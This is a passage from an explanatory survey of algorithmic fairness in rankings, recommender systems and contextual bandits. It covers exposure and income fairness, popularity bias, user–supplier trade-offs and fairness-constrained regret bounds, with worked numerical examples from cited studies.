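| Nash welfare | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Nash welfare, $\alpha=1$ | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

They also simulated 100 users, 50 items and five visible positions. Nash welfare produced almost no envy. When a few items were far more popular than the rest, maximising clicks left 80% of items with at least 10% fewer clicks than they would have had in random lists. This happened to 40% of items under proportional exposure and practically none under Nash welfare. Users lost more as popularity became more skewed. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 still cut envy by more than 40% compared with proportional exposure, and users lost at most about 4%.

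The results were less clear on a standard classification dataset, where data points stood in for users and labels for items. With $\alpha=1$, users did slightly better than under proportional exposure and fewer items fell below the random baseline, but there was more envy.

Computing these policies is slow because it requires a probability for every combination of user, item and position. *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (Uehara, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) presents a method about 1,000 times faster than commercial software. The method repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of each probability table until they add up to the required totals.

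### When the value of a view changes

Clicks are still only a stand-in for income, and the income from a view can change quickly. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the field. Two news agencies publish equally good reports of the same event. The first position gets 60% of the attention and the second 40%. Agency A is first to begin with and agency B is first an hour later, so their total exposure is equal. But by then half the readers have lost interest, so A gets $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$ units of interested attention and B gets $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. Taking turns, the usual way to even out exposure, therefore favours whoever goes first when interest fades.

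Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, propose income fairness as a remedy. If $E_i(t)$ is item $i$'s exposure at time $t$ and $\mu_i(t)$ is what one unit of exposure earns it then, the item's income is

$$I_i = \sum_t \mu_i(t)\, E_i(t)$$

and income, not exposure, must be proportional to relevance. The two rules coincide if a view always earns the same for everyone. They diverge when earnings per view rise and fall over time, as they do for restaurants at lunchtime.

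Li and colleagues took earnings curves from the records of an advertising company and an online shop, and assigned them arbitrarily to documents in two search benchmarks. On one benchmark, their algorithm reduced income unfairness to 1.21, compared with 1.34 for the best rival and 24.18 for sorting by relevance. Its ranking quality was 12% lower than that of sorting by relevance. They had also adapted all the rival fairness methods to equalise income, so the experiment shows which method does this best, but not how unequal incomes would be under an ordinary exposure rule.

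Under income fairness, if one of two equally relevant shops earns half as much per view, it must get twice as many views. This seems fair if the shop earns less because its items appear while its customers are asleep, but not if the reason is bad product photos.

Suppliers may also want different things from a ranking. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, observe that a new brand may mostly want to be seen, while an established one cares about sales. They give each supplier its own values for a view and a sale, and require each supplier's total gain to be proportional to what it expects. Exposure fairness is the special case in which only views count and expectations equal relevance. Finding these values is difficult. If expectations are fixed, a supplier could get more views by understating the value of a view.

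### Keeping people on a matching service

On dating and recruitment sites, the people being ranked are also users who can leave, and a match requires both people to show interest. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, extend envy-freeness to both sides of such a market. On simulated data and data from a Japanese dating service, their version of Nash welfare almost eliminated envy and still produced a competitive number of matches.

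Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, argue that rules for fair exposure are an unreliable way to keep people from leaving a service. In records from a Japanese dating service, people with few matches were much more likely to leave, and the first few matches made the most difference. Exposure in proportion to popularity helps only if popular people need more matches to stay than unpopular people do.

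Their alternative, MRet, estimates how each person's chance of staying rises with their number of matches. It then recommends whoever adds most to the combined chances of staying for the person who sees the recommendation and the person recommended. Finding the best list is NP-hard, but if each extra match adds less to the chance of staying than the one before, scoring each candidate and sorting by score maximises a lower bound on the gain.

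In a simulation with 1,000 people on each side, MRet kept more users than the alternatives, with only about 70% as many matches as the method that maximised matches. That method kept hardly more people than random recommendations. Proportional exposure gave some people more matches than they needed and others too few, and equal exposure did only slightly better. But the simulation drew people's popularity separately from the number of matches they needed, so a rule that follows popularity was bound to misallocate matches.

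In a second simulation, based on data from the dating service, matches were rare. Proportional exposure and random lists kept fewer people on the service than maximising matches did, and MRet again kept the most. This is better evidence, but it still relies on estimated curves. People who use a service eagerly probably get more matches and would stay longer anyway, so the curves may overstate how much an extra match helps keep someone on the service.

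Even if MRet works perfectly, retention is a poor substitute for fairness. If someone would stay without any matches, giving them one doesn't increase retention, so recommending them does little for MRet's objective. Retention also falls when a user leaves a dating service because it found them a partner.

### Prejudice, spillovers and copies

Patro and colleagues describe several other ways in which a ranking with fair exposure can have unfair results. One is prejudice among its readers. Suppose the first three positions get 60%, 30% and 10% of an employer's attention. One employer sees a red worker followed by two blue ones, and another sees a blue worker followed by two red ones. Across the two rankings, each group gets one unit of exposure, equal to one employer's full attention. If the second employer ignores the blue worker and treats the two red workers as first and second, the red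 group gets 1.5 units of effective attention and the blue group gets 0.4.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers and choose four people from lists of ten for shopping, event staffing and moving jobs. The candidates came from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, and three in each list were women. Re-ranking with LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm generally led participants to choose more women. Re-ranking helped less in jobs where employers persistently preferred one gender, and more when the women's profiles resembled the men's. It didn't help where participants already chose men and women at equal rates. The choices were hypothetical, but they are closer to actual hiring than simulated clicks are.

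An impact-based rule would show blue workers to other employers, who might hire them, instead of the prejudiced one. This would get the blue workers more work, but it would also give the prejudiced employer lists that suit their prejudice.

Items also affect one another's exposure. Patro and colleagues give an example in which a shop recommends five products equally often, and 20% of the visitors to each product's page move on to one of two similar products shown there. Because some products appear as "similar" more often than others, two end up with 24% of the exposure each and another with 16%. A shop can correct this by accounting for traffic between its own pages when it sets the main recommendations. It has less control over visitors who arrive from search engines, or over early popularity, which brings clicks that raise an item's later rank.

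Suppliers can also gain exposure by listing duplicates. If two suppliers each have two equally relevant items and every item gets equal exposure, each supplier gets 50% of the total. A supplier can raise its share to 60% by listing a copy of one item. Nash welfare has the same weakness, because each copy counts as a separate item in the product it maximizes. Patro and colleagues suggest basing relevance partly on things that are hard to copy, such as a long record of reviews, but this would disadvantage honest newcomers. Counting exposure by supplier also helps, but suppliers can get around it by opening a second account.

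### Data for measuring impact

Most public datasets record little besides ratings or clicks, so they can't show whether any of this happens in practice. Patro and colleagues ask for dated records of what each user saw, including the page layout, advertisements and "similar items" boxes, and of how suppliers changed their behaviour in response. They also want to know how reliable the reviews and demographic labels are. Privacy law may limit the collection of data on race or sex, and platforms have little reason to share the rest. Until platforms share it, Patro and colleagues recommend simulations, whose results depend on assumptions about how people behave.

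Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell what a position is worth, because items in high positions usually differ from those in low ones. To measure this, a platform would have to swap some items at random, much as Google did with its random pairs, and record the resulting sales or jobs as well as clicks.

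## Fairness to the users and the suppliers of a recommender system

A recommender system affects both its users, who want lists that suit them, and its suppliers, who want an audience for their items. Unlike a search engine, which can give the same list to everyone who types the same query, a recommender makes a separate list for each user. It can therefore serve some users well and others badly, regardless of how it treats suppliers.

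User-side fairness usually means that different groups of users get equally good lists. If $\overline{Q}_A$ and $\overline{Q}_B$ are the average quality of the lists that groups $A$ and $B$ receive, the requirement is

$$\overline{Q}_A - \overline{Q}_B = 0$$

Researchers mostly measure quality by NDCG, which is a list's discounted cumulative gain divided by the highest possible value, so a perfect list scores 1.

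Supplier-side fairness concerns exposure, added up over every user's list. If supplier $s$ has the items $I_s$, and $e_{ui}$ is the exposure of item $i$ in user $u$'s list, the supplier's total is

$$E(s) = \sum_u \sum_{i \in I_s} e_{ui}$$

Someone still has to choose how much total exposure each group should get. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024) lists exposure in proportion to the size of each group's catalogue as an option, alongside equal exposure and exposure in proportion to relevance. If small record labels supply 20 of a service's 100 songs, the catalogue-size target gives them a fifth of all exposure, while equal exposure for small and large labels gives them half.

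Exposure for suppliers is scarce, but Ekstrand and Pera (2022) point out in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* that giving one user good recommendations usually takes nothing from another. A rule that only penalises differences in recommendation quality between users ignores this, and a service can satisfy it by making the better lists worse. Ekstrand and Pera prefer to fix the cause of the bad lists. For example, a music service that does badly in one region because its data on that region's songs are poor should improve the data.

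### Errors in predicted ratings

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings of users with similar tastes. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) proposed four measures of whether such predictions are worse for one group. For a single item, let $e_W$ be women's average predicted rating minus their average true rating, and let $e_M$ be the same difference for men.

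Suppose women rate a computer science course 4 on average and men rate it 3, and the model predicts 3.5 for everyone. Then $e_W = -0.5$ and $e_M = 0.5$.

| Measure | Formula for one item | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Value unfairness | $\lvert e_W - e_M \rvert$ | 1 |
| Absolute unfairness | $\big\lvert \lvert e_W \rvert - \lvert e_M \rvert \big\rvert$ | 0 |
| Underestimation unfairness | $\lvert \max(0,-e_W) - \max(0,-e_M) \rvert$ | 0.5 |
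| Overestimation unfairness | $\lvert \max(0,e_W) - \max(0,e_M) \rvert$ | 0.5 |
| Non-parity | gap between average predictions | 0 |

The first four are averaged over all items. Non-parity, an older measure based on independence, gives this model a perfect score even though the model would steer interested women away from the course. A model that correctly predicted 4 for women and 3 for men would have a non-parity of 1.

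Because the formulas use group averages, errors within a group can cancel out. If a model predicts the men's ratings of the course correctly, but its predictions are a point too high for half the women and a point too low for the other half, all four new measures are zero.

Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses. In the most skewed version, few women and most men enjoyed science and technology, and students were more likely to rate some kinds of course than others. Penalising value unfairness during training reduced it from 0.65 to 0.25 and the squared prediction error from 0.32 to 0.13. Penalising non-parity instead slightly increased value unfairness.

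The method reduced unfairness much less on real data. On MovieLens film ratings, the same penalty lowered value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, with almost no change in error. The simulation shows that unequal data can cause unequal errors even when users rate honestly, but the MovieLens result is the better guide to how much a penalty helps.

### Recommendations independent of a protected attribute

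A stricter aim is that a user's gender should make no difference to what they are shown. As Ekstrand and Pera define it, recommendation independence requires, for every item $i$,

$$P(i \text{ recommended} \mid A) = P(i \text{ recommended} \mid B)$$

Giving men and women equal lists makes sense for job advertisements, where a difference between the lists may repeat a stereotype. It is harder to defend for films. In the MovieLens data, women rate musicals higher than men do and watch more of them, so equal lists would give some users worse recommendations.

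Researchers often test a weaker condition, that predicted scores have the same overall distribution in both groups. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical. A model can score 0 and still recommend completely different films to men and women. Suppose it gives women a 5 for every romance and a 1 for every action film, and gives men the reverse. If there are equally many romances and action films, the two distributions are identical.

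### What mitigation achieved in 2022

By 2022 there were many methods for making recommenders fairer to users, but researchers had tested them on different data and mostly compared them with using no fairness method. Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, collected 15 published methods and could get only 8 to work, even after asking the methods' developers for code. They tested these 8 on MovieLens, with 6,040 users, and on listening records from 268 users of the music site LastFM. They split the users into two groups by gender and, separately, by age.

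The table shows results for four of the methods, before and after mitigation, for gender on MovieLens. Each method ran on a recommendation model that its inventors had used. The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

| Method | List quality (NDCG) | Gap in quality | Gap in score distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rank lists to even out quality | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.020 → 0.015 | 0.026 → 0.006 |
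| Train on equal amounts of data from each group | 0.137 → 0.131 | 0.031 → 0.024 | 0.074 → 0.052 |
| Base predictions on equal numbers of similar men and women | 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.032 → 0.115 |
| Cluster users and films independently of gender | 0.044 → 0.021 | 0.006 → 0.004 | 0.013 → 0.025 |

Most methods barely changed the quality of the lists, but most also barely changed fairness, and preserving quality is easier when a method does little. Two of the four methods also moved the score distributions further apart, including one designed to make recommendations independent of gender.

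Independence and equal quality often conflicted. A method that trained predicted ratings to be independent of gender cut the distribution gap on MovieLens from 0.056 to 0.032, but widened the gap in prediction error from 0.029 to 0.046. For example, the simplest recommender in the comparison suggests the most popular films to everybody, so its scores hardly depend on gender, with a distribution gap of 0.007. But popular films suit the larger gender group better, so the gap in quality was 0.035, about a third of the average quality.

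The smaller group got worse recommendation lists on MovieLens, but on LastFM the larger gender group usually did. The LastFM results are fragile, though, because they cover only 268 listeners. Boratto and colleagues could not say which method was best, because few transferred easily between recommendation models.

### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can recommend items from a written description of a user, which creates new sources of bias. The model may have learned from its training text to associate a name or a way of writing with certain tastes. In their survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) also point to the wording of the request and the order of the candidate items in it as sources of bias.

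The most common test changes one detail in the request, such as the user's gender, and compares the new list with the original. One measure divides the number of items on both lists by the number on either. If two lists of ten share six films, the result is 6/14, or 0.43. Ma and colleagues object that a changed list isn't necessarily unfair, since the new films may suit the user equally well or better. Newer tests therefore check whether the change makes the list less useful to the user, which again requires the difficult step of working out what the user wants.

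Personality may matter as well as demographics. *PerFairX* (2025) added personality traits to requests and found that users' perceptions of fairness, trust and satisfaction differed significantly between models and between wordings. A company that tests one wording may therefore learn little about other wordings.

Some combinations have hardly been studied. Few researchers have examined whether language models favour suppliers of a particular sex or race, mainly because data on suppliers' demographics are rarely available. Ma and colleagues describe the research as fragmented across different data and measures. Research on older recommenders was fragmented in the same way when Boratto and colleagues made their comparison.

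### Popularity bias

The best-documented unfairness to suppliers is that recommenders favour items that are already popular. Rahmani and colleagues define popular items as the fifth with the most interactions. On data from the review site Epinions, two neural recommenders, NeuMF and VAECF, gave popular items 99% and 92% of their recommendations. On LastFM data the shares were 99% and 77%, while an older method, WMF, gave popular items only 45%. NeuMF and VAECF were also the most accurate models, so a service that picks its model by accuracy may end up with a severe popularity bias.

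How unfair it is to recommend popular items more often depends on why they are popular. If most people like them best, their share of recommendations partly reflects merit. But accuracy tests can overstate that merit, because users have had more chances to click or rate popular items.

Rahmani and colleagues' target is also debatable. Their measure is the popular group's share of recommendations minus the unpopular group's, which is zero when each group gets half. But the popular group has a quarter as many items, so at zero an average popular item would still get four times as many recommendations as an average unpopular one. If every item were recommended equally often, the measure would be −0.6.

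### When the two sides conflict

Showing users less popular items may mean showing them things they like less. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, built a model to find out when this happens. Each user gets one recommendation, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the probability that user $i$ gets item $j$. If so, both the user and the item gain $w_{ij}$, which might be the chance of a purchase. The model compares each side's gain with the best it could hope for, so a user's gain is a fraction of what their favourite item would give, and an item's gain is a fraction of what it would get if every user saw it:

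$$U_i = \frac{\sum_j \rho_{ij} w_{ij}}{\max_j w_{ij}}, \qquad I_j = \frac{\sum_i \rho_{ij} w_{ij}}{\sum_i w_{ij}}$$

The platform does as well as it can for the worst-off user, on condition that the worst-off item gets at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the most that any policy could guarantee every item:

$$\max_\rho\, \min_i U_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_j I_j \ge \gamma\, I^*_{\min}$$

Without the condition, every user gets their favourite item and $U_i = 1$. The price of fairness is the difference between 1 and the worst-off user's $U_i$ when $\gamma = 1$.

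In an invented example, two users choose between two films. The first user values them at 0.9 and 0.1, and the second has either the same tastes or the opposite ones. A third film, which both users value at 0.2, then becomes available.

| | Opposite tastes | Identical tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Two films | 0% | 44% |
| Three films | 37% | 56% |

If there are two films and users have opposite tastes, each film benefits most from being recommended to the users who prefer it, so fairness to the films doesn't make recommendations worse for users. If users have identical tastes, each film must still get half the recommendations, so users see a film they dislike half the time. Adding a third film that is nobody's favourite makes recommendations worse for some users even when tastes differ, because fairness requires showing it to someone.

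Greenwood and colleagues prove this more generally. For two groups of users who rank any number of items in exactly opposite orders, the price of fairness is lowest when the groups are the same size and rises as their sizes diverge. They conclude that a platform should apply a supplier-side rule to all its users together, not to each segment separately, because users within a segment tend to have similar preferences.

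Part of the loss to users comes from how the model defines fairness to items. When users have identical tastes, the strictest rule gives every film the same exposure, even if everyone values one film nine times as much as another. A rule that took merit into account would reduce this loss.

The second theorem concerns new users. Suppose a third person joins the two with opposite tastes, and the platform knows nothing about them. It assumes their tastes are average, so it estimates that the three films are worth 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 to them. With no rule for items, it can flip a coin between the two films it rates highest, and the newcomer gets on average 56% of what their favourite would give. Under the strictest rule, it always shows them the film that is nobody's favourite, and they get 22%. The known users are worth much more to their own favourites than the newcomer is, so showing the newcomer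 the unwanted film takes the least value from the other two films.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that without the rule for items, a bad estimate need not deprive the worst-off user of more than half of what they could have had. With the rule, the loss can be arbitrarily close to total. Prioritizing the worst-off user doesn't prevent this, because the platform estimates that the newcomer is doing fine.

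They tested both results on research papers, measuring the value of recommending a new paper to an author by its similarity to the author's earlier papers. They repeatedly drew 200 computer science papers and 500 authors. Guaranteeing every paper up to 90% of the best possible minimum only slightly reduced the average value to authors, and the loss rose steeply only close to 100%. The loss was larger among authors with similar interests, as the theorem predicts.

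The harm to new users did not get worse, because when the platform knew nothing about a tenth of the authors, the worst-off author already did so badly that the rule for papers made little difference. This is only mildly reassuring, since newcomers were badly served either way. The measure of value is also crude, because text similarity explained only about 9% of the variation in which papers authors later cited.

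A more serious limit is that each user gets only one recommendation, while real services show many. *Equity by Design?* (2026) tested longer lists on three datasets. Full fairness to suppliers barely reduced users' utility when each user got one item, but reduced it by 15% to 25% when each got ten. Milder rules could improve simulated sales by moving exposure away from suppliers who already had plenty. The case that a platform can be fair to suppliers without harming users is therefore weak for a page of ten products, unless the platform accepts less than full fairness.

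### Methods that pursue both aims

Rahmani and colleagues take the lists from an existing recommender and re-rank them. If $S_{ui}$ is the predicted relevance of item $i$ to user $u$, and $A_{ui}$ is 1 if the item makes the user's final list and 0 if not, they maximise

$$\sum_{u,i} S_{ui} A_{ui} - \lambda_1\, \text{DCF} - \lambda_2\, \text{DPF}$$

DCF is the gap in list quality between two groups of users, such as the most active 5% and everyone else. DPF is the gap in exposure between popular and unpopular items. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each gap matters.

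They ran this on eight datasets with four recommenders and report that it improved fairness on both sides with little or no loss of accuracy. For VAECF on the Epinions data, the gap between active and inactive users fell from 0.038 to 0.032, and accuracy fell by about 1%. The popular fifth's share of recommendations fell only from 92% to 89%. Correcting only for users left that share at 92%, so improving fairness to users did not improve fairness to suppliers.

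Their headline score is unreliable because it averages the two gaps without removing their signs, so a reversed gap counts as an improvement. In one LastFM test, users who mostly listened to popular music started with better lists than the others. Re-ranking cut the quality of their lists by 86%, to far below that of the others, and lowered overall accuracy by 15%, yet the headline score improved by 149%.

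A platform may also face several demands at once from suppliers. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, treat this as a kind of election. They tested it on films and on microloans, small loans that individuals fund online. For the loans there were three demands, each with its own definition of fairness:

- loans above $5,000 should appear near the top of lists
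- loans from countries that attract little funding should get as much exposure, for their number, as others
- loans in neglected sectors should make up 20% of recommendations

A software agent represents each demand and tracks how well recent lists have met it. When a lender arrives, a lottery picks one agent with probability proportional to its demand's shortfall multiplied by the square of how much the lender likes loans that meet the demand. If a demand is 0.4 short of its target and the lender's liking for such loans is 0.5, its weight is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$. If another demand is 0.2 short and the lender's liking is 1, its weight is 0.2, so its agent is twice as likely to be picked. The system then combines the chosen agent's ranking with the recommender's, either by using a voting rule or by adding points to the items the agent favours.

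Adding points worked best. On the loans, it raised the combined fairness score above 0.9 out of 1 without noticeably reducing accuracy. Always picking the most neglected demand, regardless of what the lender liked, was also fair but less accurate. Matching demands to willing users is probably the most useful idea, and it fits the theorem about diverse tastes.

Greenwood and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that users with flexible tastes end up bearing most of the burden of fairness to suppliers, which gives them a reason to pretend to be fussier than they are. Aird and colleagues leave fairness to users for future work, and they chose the targets themselves without consulting any borrowers.

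### Feedback from recommendations to data

A recommender learns from what users do with its earlier recommendations. Suppose two songs are equally good, but one has 60 plays and the other has 40. The service recommends the more popular song to each new listener, and half of them play it. After 1,000 listeners, the first song has 560 plays and the second still has 40. A model that treats plays as a sign of quality now rates the first song 14 times as highly, and there is no new data on the second song to correct this because the service never recommended it.

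The same loop can harm users. Yao and Huang note that if a service rarely recommends science courses to women, it collects few of their ratings for those courses and can't learn which women would like them. When they simulated such uneven ratings, all four of their error measures rose, and non-parity rose most sharply. When they simulated an uneven mix of users instead, the four error measures rose more, but non-parity hardly changed. A service that tracked only non-parity could therefore miss a growing problem if its mix of users changed. The simulation covers a single round, so it doesn't measure how quickly any of these measures would change over time.

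Measures of popularity bias can understate suppliers' gains over time. Recommendations create interactions, so an unpopular item that the service promotes may soon count as popular. It then leaves the unpopular group, whose share of exposure can stay low even though individual suppliers have gained. Tracking the same items from month to month would avoid this.

Aird and colleagues' system does respond to change. A demand that has met its target drops out of the lottery until it falls behind again, so its fairness score should stay near the target. But they tested the system on recorded tastes, as Rahmani and colleagues and Boratto and colleagues did with their methods. None of these experiments retrained a recommender on users' reactions to the fairer lists, so they don't show whether the gains would last.

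### Fairness work at large companies

People who run recommenders have to deal with all of this at once. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers in 2022 who build recommenders at seven companies, each with over a billion customers a year. Each interview lasted 45 minutes to an hour.

All 11 practitioners spent at most a tenth of their time on fairness. They usually started with measures from earlier projects, often based on intuition, and typically wrote more than five new ones for each system. Half had trouble reusing their companies' old measures because nobody had documented them. Every company had a fairness team, but it usually got involved only once a model was running, and most engineers could decide whether to act on its advice. They found the legal team much easier to work with because it got involved early and gave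 clear answers.

Published research was little help to these engineers. Most of the methods above compare two groups, but one engineer spoke of thousands of groups, many with too little data to check. Tests on past data also couldn't predict how people would react to a new system, so engineers often found problems only after launch. They were unwilling to try published fixes on a live system, and one said that if performance dropped a lot, "it is a disaster." That caution seems reasonable, because barely half of the published methods that Boratto and colleagues tried could be made to work.

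Eleven volunteers can't show how common these problems are, and people who agree to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Yan and colleagues recommend bringing in fairness teams earlier and documenting every measure, which would cost little. They also want companies to fund research on fairness across very large numbers of groups, since the companies have the money and the data.

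## Choosing fairly among options whose merit is still unknown

When a bandit algorithm's options are people, trying one means passing over another. Suppose a lender estimates that 60% of applicants from one town repay, give or take 5 points, and 50% from another, give or take 20. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, a common family, pick the option with the highest plausible reward. The second town's upper limit is 70% and the first's is 65%, so the applicant from the second town gets the loan. If applicants from the first town really are more likely to repay, the lender has turned down the better applicant to collect data on the other.

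### A rule about who may have the better chance

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed a rule against this. In their model each arm is a group, and one applicant from each group arrives in every round. Let $x_j^t$ be what the lender knows about the applicant from group $j$ in round $t$, called the context. Let $f_j(x_j^t)$ be that applicant's expected reward, such as the chance of repayment, and $\pi_j^t$ the probability that the algorithm picks them, given its data so far. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair of applicants in every round must satisfy

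$$\pi_j^t > \pi_{j'}^t \quad \text{only if} \quad f_j(x_j^t) > f_{j'}(x_{j'}^t)$$

Under this rule, a worse applicant never has a better chance of being picked than a better one. The rule compares applicants by expected reward, so it doesn't need the separate measure of distance between people that individual fairness requires. It also looks harmless to the lender, since always picking the best applicant satisfies it.

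The difficulty is that two equally good applicants must have equal chances, so the algorithm can't favour either until the data rule out a tie.

It seems reasonable to insist that the algorithm follow the rule in every round, even though UCB's bad choices become rarer with time. If their number grows like the square root of the number of rounds, a lender that makes a million loans still makes about 1,000 bad choices. The follow-up paper *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) adds that allowing a small fraction of unfair rounds could allow discrimination against an equally small group of people.

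### Chains of overlapping intervals

The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues, FairBandits, is easiest to follow without contexts, when each arm has a fixed average reward. It keeps an estimate of each average and a confidence interval around it. After $n$ trials of an arm, the interval in round $t$ extends on each side of the estimate by

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((\pi t)^2/3\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. With $\delta = 0.05$ and three arms tried equally often, $B$ is 0.16 after 1,000 rounds and 0.06 after 10,000.

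Call two arms linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. In each round the algorithm finds the arm with the highest upper limit and picks at random, with equal chances, among all the arms chained to it. It drops the others for good. Here is an invented run with three arms whose true averages are 0.68, 0.58 and 0.42:

| Stage | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Chances | Expected loss per round |
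|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60–0.80 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.30–0.50 | A, B and C: 1/3 each | 0.12 |
| Later | 0.62–0.74 | 0.52–0.64 | 0.36–0.48 | A and B: 1/2 each | 0.05 |
| Final | 0.65–0.71 | 0.55–0.61 | Dropped | A: always | 0 |

In the early stage, A and C have the same chance of being chosen, which looks wasteful because their intervals don't overlap, so A is almost certainly better than C. But B might be tied with A, and it might also be tied with C, so B needs the same chance as each of them. That makes A's chance equal to C's. C drops out only when its interval separates from B's.

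The proof of fairness starts from the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its arm's true average in every round. Every arm outside the chain is then worse than every arm inside it, and the arms inside all have the same chance of being chosen.

### The cost of waiting for proof

For $k$ arms and $T$ rounds, and a sufficiently small $\delta$, Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret of FairBandits is at most of order

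$$\sqrt{k^3\, T \ln(Tk/\delta)}$$

This regret, divided by $T$, becomes small only once $T$ is well above $k^3$. Without the fairness rule, an algorithm needs on the order of $k$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, fairness therefore raises the number of rounds from 10 to 1,000 for ten arms, and from 100 to a million for a hundred arms. In the long run, fairness multiplies the worst-case regret by about $k$, since even an unrestricted algorithm can't do better than order $\sqrt{kT}$.

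Any fair algorithm can lose a constant amount per round for at least order $k^3 \ln(1/\delta)$ rounds. In the proof, arm $i$ has an average reward of either $1/3 + i/3k$ or $1/3 + (i+1)/3k$, with equal probability, so any two neighbours have a one in four chance of being tied. Telling an arm's two possible values apart takes about $k^2$ trials, because they differ by only $1/3k$. Until then the algorithm has to play all $k$ arms equally, and giving each one $k^2$ trials takes $k^3$ rounds. During those rounds it earns about 1/2 per round, while the best arm would earn at least 2/3.

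The ladder is a worst case. A lender with three groups whose repayment rates are far apart would break the chain much sooner.

When contexts matter, how much fairness increases regret depends on the kind of function the algorithm has to learn. Joseph and colleagues show that learning fairly is about as hard as learning to predict only when the prediction is almost certain to be accurate, and to abstain otherwise. This is manageable for linear functions but not for checklists, such as a rule that people repay if they have a degree, a clean driving record and no past default. An unrestricted algorithm can treat each applicant as unqualified until the data show otherwise, and its regret is at most of order $k^2 d$ for $k$ groups and $d$ yes-or-no features. But it sometimes rejects a qualified applicant in favour of an equally qualified one. Under the fairness rule, regret grows like $2^d$ in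 the worst case. With two groups and 30 features, that is about a billion instead of 120, ignoring constants.

The follow-up paper makes the linear-reward setting more realistic. It no longer assumes that each group sends exactly one applicant, and it lets the firm hire one, several or all of the qualified people. When the firm picks one of at most $k$ applicants with $d$ features each, regret is of order $dk\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the earlier method's bound for linear rewards grew as $T^{4/5}$.

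Joseph and colleagues also study infinitely many options, where the best choice may have others arbitrarily close to it. If the options form a shape with corners, such as a square, a linear reward is highest at a corner. An algorithm can then learn fairly, but its regret rises as the gap between the best and second-best corners shrinks. If the options form a circle, every point has neighbours too similar to tell apart from it, so the chain runs all the way round and a fair algorithm has to choose at random forever. Real applicant pools are finite, but applicants in larger pools tend to have closer neighbours, which makes the chains longer.

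### From log T to log² T

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies the rule to platforms such as those that choose which video creator to show each viewer. The creators are fixed arms, and the viewer is the context. This version is stricter because the rule must hold for every possible viewer at once, including kinds that have not yet arrived. The probability of any violation, over all viewers and rounds, must be at most about $1/T$.

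For linear rewards, they proved that the lowest achievable worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\log^2 T$. Without the fairness rule, it is of order $\log T$. Ignoring constants, these are about 191 and 14 for a million rounds.

Near-ties account for the difference. After $t$ rounds, the typical error in comparing two creators is about $1/\sqrt{t}$. An ordinary algorithm mostly chooses wrongly for viewers whose true values for the two creators differ by less than that. Zhang and Wang assume that the share of viewers whose values differ by less than a given amount is at most proportional to that amount. So roughly $1/\sqrt{t}$ of viewers are affected, each loses at most about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the expected loss in round $t$ is about $1/t$. Over $T$ rounds, these losses add up to about $\log T$.

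A fair algorithm has to be almost certain of the order before it favours anyone, so it keeps choosing at random until the difference exceeds about $\sqrt{\log T/t}$. Compared with acting on the typical error, this increases both the share of viewers affected and the loss for each by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. The loss in round $t$ becomes $\log T/t$, and the total becomes $\log^2 T$.

This is a small sacrifice for such a strong guarantee, but it depends on near-ties being uncommon and on each creator being clearly the best for some viewers. In simulations with ten arms and 5,000 rounds, the fair algorithm made far fewer unfair decisions than standard algorithms, and its regret was on a similar scale.

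### Similar people, similar chances

The merit rule compares the options available in one round. It doesn't compare people who arrive at different times, so a lender that has finished learning can approve one applicant and refuse a nearly identical one the next day. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, rule this out by bringing individual fairness to bandits with two options, such as lending and refusing. If $p(x)$ is the chance that a person with context $x$ gets the first option, then for any two people

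$$|p(x) - p(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

A smaller $L$ makes the rule stricter. Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected profit on a loan is the score minus 0.5, and $L = 2$. The best fair policy raises the chance of a loan steadily from 0% at a score of 0.25 to 100% at 0.75. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 have chances of 48% and 52%, whereas the merit rule would allow 0% and 100%.

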